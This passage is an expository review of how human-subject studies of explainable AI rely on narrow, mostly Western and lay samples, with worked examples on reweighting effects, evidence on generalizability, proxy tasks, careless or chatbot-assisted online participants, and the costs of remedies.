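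An earlier study, *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023), examined 220 papers, of which 150 (68.2%) had broad conclusions and 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their number of participants. Both studies drew their papers from the same 2,523 search results, so they don't confirm each other independently.

The 2023 paper reports no evidence that broader conclusions went with larger samples. Among the 126 quantitative studies, those with broad conclusions tended to have larger samples, but the correlation of 0.17 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). When Peters and Carman excluded papers that had not yet passed peer review, the correlation rose only slightly, to 0.21, but became significant (p = 0.027). Both results are better read as a weak link than as no link. Sample size is also a poor test of whether a broad claim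 has support, since a larger sample of Americans gives a more precise figure for Americans but doesn't show whether the finding applies to other people.

The appendix to the 2023 paper contains at least one mistake. It says that 36 papers justified their sample size after the exclusions, although the full set had only 26.

Reviews of explanation studies have mostly overlooked this issue. Peters and Carman (2024) also examined 34 such reviews and found that 32 did not mention WEIRD sampling and 28 drew conclusions without limiting them to the populations studied. The only review that warned against overgeneralising also overgeneralised its own conclusions.

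### Comparison with human-computer interaction

Explanation research is part of human-computer interaction, and that wider field might have the same narrow samples. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) checked 2,768 papers that had human participants and were presented at CHI, the field's main conference, from 2016 to 2020. They report that 73% of findings came from Western samples.

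Peters and Carman compare this 73% with their own 81.3% and suggest that explanation research may have a worse problem. But their figure is a share of papers, while the 73% is a share of samples (1,102 of 1,507), so a CHI paper that recruited in six countries counts six times. A fairer comparison uses the list of countries and regions in Peters and Carman's appendix, which has 168 entries when each is counted once per paper. About 141 of them (84%) are Western.

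| | Explanation studies | CHI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a known country | 107 of 206 | 1,076 of 2,768 |
| Samples from the United States | 32% | 33% |
| Samples from other Western countries | 52% | 40% |
| All Western samples | 84% | 73% |

(Linxen and colleagues give the American share of samples as 45.8%, but they seem to have divided the 493 American samples by the number of papers.)

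Explanation research looks more Western than its parent field because its non-American samples are more often European, Canadian or Australian, not because it uses more Americans. The gap may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because the Western share at CHI fell from 84% in 2016 to 70% in 2020, and most of the explanation studies date from the end of that period or later.

Both columns leave out many papers that didn't name a country. Linxen and colleagues filled some of the gaps by assuming, for instance, that a "local university" was in the authors' country. This is sensible, but it makes their finding that 81% of papers recruited in at least one author's country partly circular.

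### Studies in the Global South

A search for explainable AI research on poorer countries found few papers. Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022), in *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, combined eight terms for explainable AI with 24 for places and communities, such as "developing countries", "rural" and "India". From 208 initial results, they kept 16 papers, all published between 2019 and 2021. They put the total number of explainable AI papers from those years at about 18,000.

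Thirteen of the 16 studies applied a technical method such as SHAP to local data. Only three involved the people the system was for, and only one attempted to deploy a system with them. One of the three was the 2021 interview study of Indian community health workers by Okolo, Kamath and others. In another, clothing designers and buyers at an Indian fashion house helped develop a sales forecasting tool and were asked afterwards whether it was useful.

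Six of the papers were about India, probably in part because the search terms named India, Kenya and South Africa but not Brazil, China or Nigeria. The search would find a Brazilian study only if it used one of the more general terms, and would miss any study in Portuguese. The true number of papers is therefore higher than 16, though it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. A later review by Anuyah, Wan and colleagues, *Cultural Considerations in AI Systems for the Global South*, covers AI systems in general but draws on only 12 papers.

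### Lay participants and experts

Peters and Carman (2023) also sorted the 220 papers by the kind of user each one tested. Lay users were the only participants in 152 papers (69.1%), technical experts such as programmers in 23, and domain experts such as doctors or lawyers in 14 (6.4%). Another 19 papers combined lay users with technical experts, and 9 combined domain experts with technical experts.

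"Lay" was partly a default category, because it included students and online workers whose background the paper did not specify. In 107 of the 152 lay papers, Peters and Carman found no evidence that the researchers had asked about technical background, so some of these participants may have been programmers. Of those 107 papers, 84 still drew broad conclusions.

The scheme also had no category for studies that compare lay people with domain experts, the comparison needed to test for moderation by domain expertise. The five categories add up to 217 papers, so such studies may be among the three left over.

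Interview studies have a very different balance of lay and expert participants. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) splits what appear to be the same data by method. Among quantitative studies, 110 (87%) had only lay users and 6 (5%) had only experts of either kind. Among qualitative studies, 6 (22%) had only lay users and about 70% had only experts. Most quantitative evidence on how explanations change decisions therefore comes from lay people, while much of what researchers know about professionals comes from interviews.

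Other reviews report similar findings about lay participants, but their figures depend on what they count. Ma found that nearly half of the studies in her survey recruited non-experts through crowdsourcing websites. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the vast majority of studies included non-experts and that most measures of expertise are self-ratings.

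*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, 57 of which described participants' knowledge of the subject. Domain experts took part in 35 studies, which is 61% of those 57 but only 29% of all 121. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because researchers who recruit experts have a strong reason to report it. Only 34 of the 121 studies reported what participants knew about AI.

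Most of these 121 studies were also small. The average was 95 participants, and 81 studies had fewer than 100. By the earlier formula, a study of 100 people who each saw only one version of the advice would probably detect moderation only if the explanation's effect differed between two equally sized groups by at least 1.1 standard deviations, and few explanations have an effect that large on anyone.

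Medical studies are an exception to the shortage of domain experts, but they are even smaller. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) gives an average of 34.5 participants per study. For most of the 116 groups of participants it identifies, the researchers did not report any knowledge of AI. Only nine groups are known to have had both medical and AI knowledge. These studies can show how doctors react to explanations, but they provide very little evidence about whether doctors who understand machine learning react differently.

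### Recording a characteristic without analysing it

Even when researchers describe their participants well, they seldom use the information. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) examined 158 studies from 124 papers published between 2017 and 2022. The studies tested explanations for recommendations, such as a website's reasons for suggesting a film or restaurant.

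The participants were mostly young and well educated. Most average ages were between 20 and 40, and in every study that gave a breakdown by education, most participants had a bachelor's degree or were studying for one. Wardatzky and colleagues could establish the country of 7,646 participants. Of these, 3,381 (44%) lived in the United States and 967 in Japan, the next largest group.

Here is how often researchers recorded some characteristics, and how often they analysed whether these made a difference:

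| Characteristic | Studies that recorded it | Studies that analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 114 | 4 |
| Location | 74 | 1 |
| Education | 51 | 4 |
| Need for cognition | 11 | 8 |

Researchers routinely collect age and location, but they measure need for cognition only when they plan to use it. Many of the 74 studies recruited in one country, so they could not compare locations. But almost any study that recorded age could have checked whether it mattered, even if most would have been too small to settle the question.

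Wardatzky and colleagues collected 165 findings about user characteristics from 31 of the papers. Slightly fewer than half reported an effect, far more than the 5% that chance alone would produce. This share doesn't measure how often moderation occurs, because researchers who find no effect may leave the analysis out of the paper. The findings also include simple associations, such as younger participants rating explanations higher, which are not evidence of moderation.

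### How many papers test explanations on people

All of these counts cover only studies that had participants. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, measured how common such studies are in the field. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from about a decade of research. They then searched titles and abstracts for phrases that suggest a test on people, which left 253 papers. They read these and found that 16 were off topic, 109 contained no test on people and 128 contained one, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

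This figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for words such as "user" or "human" shortly before "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 50 participants" would not match. Peters and Carman had found more than 200 papers with participants by July 2022, although they searched more databases and did not require a paper to test its own method.

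The total of 18,254 also includes work that may not need participants, such as papers by scientists who use SHAP to learn about their own data. Suh and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which tested explanations on users. The share depends on which papers one counts, but testing on people is uncommon by either measure.

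Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many omitted participants' expertise, workplace or relationship to the authors. That relationship matters because a colleague may be a competent judge of an explanation but is also likely to be lenient. Many papers used college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists, and some had only two or three domain experts.

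Suh and colleagues' search extended beyond 2022, but they did not count participants' countries and left the balance of experts and students to future work. Peters and Carman's search ended a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can't tell from their figures whether studies of chatbots recruit more widely. Peters and Carman also suggest that the growth of AI research in China may have offset some of the Western bias, especially in papers written in Chinese, which they did not search.

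## What can be inferred from lay convenience samples

A convenience sample can differ greatly from the target population and still give an accurate estimate of an explanation's average effect. If an explanation raises everyone's accuracy by four points, researchers will find an effect of about four points whether they run the experiment on students, online workers or loan officers. The sample's average is misleading when the effect varies with a characteristic that is more or less common in the sample than in the target population.

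### Reweighting the results

Researchers who know the effect on each group can work out the average effect on a different mix of people:

target effect = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)

Suppose that adding explanations to a lending tool's advice changes accuracy by +6 points among lay people and −2 points among experts (all the figures in this example are invented). In an online sample that is 95% lay, the average effect is

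0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (−2) = +5.6

At a bank where 80% of the tool's users are experts, it would be

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.4

The researchers would report a clear benefit, and a bank that acted on their report would end up with slightly worse decisions.

To use the formula, researchers must have measured whatever makes the effect vary. If they recorded age but not lending experience, they could reweight the sample to match the ages of the bank's staff, but the result would probably stay close to +5.6. It would look more trustworthy without being more accurate. Members of each group in the sample must also respond like members of the same group in the target population. This may not hold for a loan officer on a survey website, who might have left banking years ago.

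Every group in the target population must also appear in the sample. With no experts in the sample, no weighting can recover the effect on them. Researchers can then only calculate a range from what they consider possible. If the effect on experts could lie anywhere from −10 to +10 points, the effect at the bank lies between

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6.8

and

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = +9.2

This range is too wide to be much use, but the calculation shows that the bank needs to find out how much the explanation lowers experts' accuracy. Average accuracy improves as long as that drop is less than 1.5 points, because 0.2 × 6 = 0.8 × 1.5.

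At a firm where only 20% of users are experts, the range would be +2.8 to +6.8, so the lay experiment alone would be enough to show that the explanation helps on average. Some explanations are also meant for lay people. If a bank wants to explain refusals to applicants like Emily, ordinary adults are much closer to its target population than loan officers are.

Including a handful of experts hardly helps. Imagine an experiment with 400 people, 20 of them experts, in which half the experts and half the non-experts see explanations. Each person judges ten loans, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, about what chance alone would produce if they get 70% right. The estimated effect on the experts would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The reweighted estimate for the bank would range from about −11 to +10, which is even wider than the range calculated with no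 experts.

### Evidence that different samples give similar results

Convenience samples have a fairly good record of reproducing results from nationally representative samples. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 pairs of American survey experiments. In each pair, the original used a nationally representative sample, and the replication gave the same materials to workers on Mechanical Turk. Earlier research had found that the originals and replications had similar average effects.

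Coppock and colleagues considered two possible explanations for this. Each treatment may have affected everyone about equally, or effects may have varied from person to person for reasons unrelated to whether someone works on Mechanical Turk. If effects are uniform, almost any sample will do, but if they vary, the effect in the next experiment might depend on a characteristic that Mechanical Turk workers have more or less of than other people.

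To tell these possibilities apart, Coppock and colleagues estimated effects separately for groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. If older people really responded more strongly to some treatment, for example, they should have done so in both versions of the experiment. That pattern was mostly absent. Within an experiment, the groups' effects clustered around the overall average, and a group with a relatively large effect in one version usually didn't stand out in the other. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the effects were mostly uniform.

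The samples differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%) of the same group in the two versions, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But no group showed significant effects in opposite directions. Effects tended to be slightly larger on Mechanical Turk, although this could be due to chance.

Some of the experiments were too small for a strict test. *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper, states that the paper's total of 101,745 survey responses counts some people more than once and that the analyses used 69,599 observations. The corrections don't change the paper's conclusions, but one pair of samples listed with 5,243 respondents had only 640 in the analysis. With so few people, the researchers would be likely to detect a difference between the samples only if the gap between two groups' responses was at least about 0.9 standard deviations larger in one sample than in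 the other.

In a larger project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychology studies with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. About half of the 125 samples took part in each study. Results depended more on the effect being studied than on the sample or setting. Eleven of the 28 effects varied significantly between samples, but the variation was usually small. The standard deviation of the true effect between sites was roughly 0.1 in eight cases and above 0.2 in only one. If an effect averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.1, it will lie between about 0.3 and 0.7 at 95% of sites.

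In Many Labs 2, most of the effects that varied between samples were among the largest, while effects near zero hardly varied, as expected if an effect that doesn't exist is absent everywhere. But an average of zero in an explanation experiment can result from opposite effects cancelling out, as in the law school experiment. Explanations have also had large effects on reliance in some experiments, including the loan study by He and colleagues. Many Labs 2 therefore gives less assurance that effects on reliance are similar between samples than the near-zero effects on accuracy would suggest.

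Klein and colleagues also compared more and less WEIRD countries and found little difference. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues argue in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024) that the project had little chance of finding one. Every sample came from a university or Mechanical Turk, and 39% of participants were in the United States. On a scale of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, the average participant's country was closer to the United States than Germany is (0.062 against 0.069). The division of countries was also crude, since it grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay.

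Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated projects with a similar mix of countries. Each simulated effect was 0.35 standard deviations in the United States, a typical size, and shrank with cultural distance until it disappeared in the most distant country. The comparison of more and less WEIRD countries detected this strong influence only 28% of the time, and only 4% of the time when the effect halved in the most distant country instead of disappearing.

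The simulation may underestimate the ability of Many Labs 2 to detect variation between samples. Even with strong cultural influence, 6% of its runs showed significant variation on one standard test, compared with 39% of effects in the real project. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues instead take this difference as a sign that the real effects varied a great deal. When they reanalysed the real data with a finer measure of culture, the conclusions hardly changed. Many Labs 2 is decent evidence that results carry over between groups of students and online workers, but weak evidence about people who are culturally far from Americans.

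### Expertise is a different case

Neither project compared lay people with experts in the task's subject. The closest characteristic Coppock and colleagues measured was education, but a doctorate in history doesn't help someone judge Emily's application. Most of their experiments tested how people's social and political attitudes respond to what they read. People can form such attitudes without expertise, but to benefit from a feature attribution, they may need to know whether the listed factors are good reasons.

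Of the two explanations that Coppock and colleagues considered, only the first could justify applying lay results to loan officers. The second requires that the effect not vary with anything that determines who takes part. A lay sample excludes experts by definition, so an effect that varies with expertise fails this requirement. A lay result carries over to officers only if expertise makes little difference to the AI explanation's effect, as the first explanation implies, or if several differences happen to cancel out.

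Coppock and colleagues also suggest being more suspicious of claims that groups respond differently, since they found so few cases. This is reasonable advice about age, gender or education, and it fits the weak results of the personality studies. It is a poor guide to expertise, because similar effects across characteristics that hardly affect a task don't show that effects will be similar across levels of expertise, which is central to it. The experiments on clinicians don't resolve this either, since most were too small to detect a moderate difference between specialists and others.

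### Tasks, stakes and practice

Researchers who replace loan officers with online workers usually have to change the experiment too. They shorten the application, remove technical terms and explain the rules in a few minutes. Coppock and colleagues point out that a result has to carry over to new treatments, outcome measures and settings as well as new people, and that their study varied only the people.

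In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that changing the task can reverse a result even when the participants come from the same source. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk for two experiments with photographs of food and a simulated AI. In the first, 183 people predicted whether the AI would decide that fat made up more than a certain percentage of a meal's nutrients. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the system is meant to support. In the second, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and an explanation.

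The explanations came in two kinds. One showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw both kinds and then chose between them:

| Share of participants who | Predicting the AI's decision | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI with similar plates more | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with similar plates | 62% | 37% |

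A designer who relied on the proxy task would have chosen the similar plates, while one who asked people their preference after the decision task would have chosen the ingredients. When the AI's advice was right, people did about equally well with either explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredients, even though most people in the decision task preferred the ingredients.

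Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the reversal happened because the two tasks required different amounts of effort. To predict the AI's decision, participants had to study its explanation, and they preferred the kind that took less thought. When they made their own decisions, they could ignore the explanation and accept the advice, and a list of ingredients might make the AI look competent. The two experiments also differed in pay ($2 and $5), and participants in the first saw the true fat content. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

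The study's evidence that explanations improved accuracy overall is weaker. People with advice alone got 68% right, and those with explanations got 74% (p = 0.02). However, only 19 people received advice alone, and the analysis treated each of their 24 answers as if it came from a different person, which probably makes the p-value too low.

Asking people to think aloud can change how they treat an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues gave the decision task to 11 people, mostly graduate students, and asked them to think aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. If only 37% of such people really preferred similar plates, eight or more out of 11 would do so about 2% of the time. These participants differed from the online workers in other ways, but thinking aloud may well have made them study the explanations more closely. The Indian health workers also thought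 aloud, so they might pay less attention to the marks on a screen during an ordinary visit than they did in the study.

Low stakes and lack of practice limit experiments on lay people, as they do experiments on clinicians. A loan officer who accepts bad advice could lose a bonus or a customer, but an online worker who judges 24 meals in ten minutes has little to lose and no time to get used to the explanations.

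These differences make it risky to compare a published lay study with a published expert study. Suppose an explanation has an effect of +6 among lay people on simplified loans and −2 among officers on real files. The difference of 8 points could come from the people or the files. If the researchers also gave officers the simplified loans and found an effect of +5, expertise would account for 1 point on those loans and the switch to real files would account for the other 7. The bank's priority would then be a more realistic task, and it might learn more from trainees on real files than from officers on simplified ones.

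### Who is answering online

Online workers may also give careless answers. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 17 of the 200 people they recruited for the proxy task and 11 of the 113 for the decision task for failing questions such as what colour the sky is. Coppock and colleagues, however, cite studies in which Mechanical Turk workers gave high-quality survey answers. Peters and Carman cite a 2017 comparison by Peer and colleagues in which Prolific participants were more attentive, honest and diverse than those on Mechanical Turk.

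All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and the websites' members and checks may have changed since, so it isn't a reliable guide to which website is better in 2026. It is still a reason to take data quality seriously.

Careless answers usually make an explanation's effect look smaller. Suppose 20% of participants always click the AI's answer without reading anything. An explanation can't change their behaviour, so a true effect of +6 points among the other 80% appears as +4.8 in the whole sample. These participants also make reliance look higher than it is. If attentive people follow half of the AI's wrong recommendations, the whole sample will follow 60%.

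Carelessness can also create a false moderator. If 10% of older participants and 40% of younger ones answer carelessly, an explanation with an effect of +6 on every attentive person and none on careless ones will seem to have an effect of +5.4 on older people and +3.6 on younger ones. Researchers might then conclude that older people make better use of explanations.

Participants who use a chatbot to complete a study create a harder problem, because their answers can look thoughtful. Most panel members probably have access to one, since nearly everyone in Truss and colleagues' Prolific sample used AI at least weekly. But access doesn't mean they use it in studies, and surveys from 2017 can't show how many do.

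A participant who pastes Emily's application into a chatbot gets a second source of advice that the researchers don't know about. In the advice-only arm, the chatbot may supply the reasons that the researchers meant to withhold. If 30% of participants in each arm answer this way, and the study tool's explanation makes no difference to them, a 10-point effect shrinks to 7 points. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it only makes such participants about equally common in both arms.

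Chatbots also make it harder to establish what a participant knows. Someone with no background in AI could now pass many screening tests by copying the questions into a chatbot. An attention check, such as a question about the colour of the sky, wouldn't catch them either. Written comments, which researchers often use to find out why people trusted a system, are especially easy to generate with a chatbot.

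Researchers could record how long people take and whether they paste text into an answer, but someone can still retype a chatbot's reply or use a second device. Repeating the experiment with a smaller, supervised group would be a better check. If the supervised participants know less, write worse comments and respond more strongly to the explanation, the online participants probably had a fair amount of help from AI.

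### Remedies and their costs

The available remedies solve different problems, and the cheap ones mostly help readers interpret a study without changing who takes part.

| Remedy | Cost | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting participants' backgrounds | A few more questions | Readers can't tell whom the results describe |
| Stating limits on generality | A paragraph | Readers apply the results too widely |
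| Choosing another recruitment website | Usually small | Careless answers and mostly American samples |
| Setting quotas | Moderate | The sample has the wrong mix of people |
| Recruiting experts | High | The effect on experts is unknown |
| Running the study at many sites | Very high | The effect in other workplaces and countries is unknown |

Reporting participants' backgrounds is worthwhile even when a study has too few experts to analyse separately. If ten studies with similar tasks each include 20 loan officers and publish their data, another researcher can combine the officers into a group of 200. This works only if all ten studies asked about lending experience, preferably in the same way. A bank could also estimate the average effect for its own staff by weighting the published effect for each group by that group's share of the staff.

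Simons and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that every empirical paper should identify its target population and justify treating its sample as representative. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Guidelines and Examples for Writing an Effective Constraints on Generality Section* also recommend discussing why a result might vary with the sample's characteristics. A statement for the lending experiment might read: "We expect these results to hold for American adults with no lending experience who are using the tool for the first time. Loan officers may respond differently because they can judge whether the listed factors matter."

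Naming the characteristic that could change the result tells readers much more than a general warning that the sample was small or not representative, and the next researcher can test whether it does. But the authors have to think of the right characteristic, and naming it does not measure the effect on officers.

Peters and Carman recommend replacing Mechanical Turk with Prolific or LabintheWild, a site that Reinecke and Gajos created to reach people outside WEIRD countries. They would also keep conventional recruitment, since people without computers can't join an online study. Changing websites may bring in more careful participants from more countries, but it won't bring in many radiologists, so the sample will still consist mostly of lay people.

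Quotas can cover lending experience as well as age, but a quota for loan officers on a general website can be filled partly by people who falsely claim to be one. Suppose 1% of members are loan officers and 2% of the others say they are, perhaps because specialist studies pay more. Out of 10,000 members, 100 real officers and 198 false claimants would pass the screening question, so only about a third of those who passed would be loan officers. A test on lending would remove many of the false claimants if they had to take it without help.

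Recruiting through employers or professional bodies avoids most of this but costs more. If a lay participant costs $5 and a verified loan officer $100, the bank could spend $10,500 on testing either 2,100 lay people or 100 lay people and 100 officers. The large lay study would give a precise estimate for a fifth of the bank's users and no information about the rest. With the earlier assumptions, the mixed study would estimate the effect across all users to within about 5 points. Splitting the sample about equally is close to the best use of the money, even though officers cost 20 times as much, because officers make up most of the bank's users.

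A margin of 5 points is still too wide to settle whether an explanation lowers experts' scores by more than 1.5 points. When experts are scarce, having each one judge more cases is an easier way to improve precision than recruiting more of them. With 40 loans per person instead of ten, luck would affect each person's score half as much, and the margin could fall to about 2.5 points, though lasting differences between people would keep it somewhat wider. Tired officers might also start to click through the cases. Spreading the loans over several days would reduce fatigue and show whether the explanation's effect changes with practice.

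Studies at many sites are the most expensive remedy, and Many Labs 2 shows that even a very large one can have little power to explain differences between sites. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recommend choosing effects and populations based on a theory that predicts a difference between the populations, and calculating in advance whether the study can detect that difference. They also recommend recording each participant's own background, since about 16% of participants in Many Labs 2, and 61% at its site in the United Arab Emirates, were born outside the country where they took part.

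In studies of AI explanations, the choice of sites matters more than their number. Recruiting at another 30 universities would add participants from more countries but few loan officers. A lender would learn more from five banks that differed in their customers, their staff's experience and their rules for overruling the software, although five sites are too few to show which of those differences caused any variation in the explanations' effect.

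Lay experiments could still save money as a first stage, since researchers can try ten explanations online and test the best two at a bank. This works for finding labels or colours that nearly everyone misreads. It is less safe for choosing between explanations that require different amounts of knowledge. In the earlier example of the complicated loan, the explanation changed only the experienced officer's behaviour, so researchers testing lay people would have seen no effect and dropped the explanation before any officer saw it.
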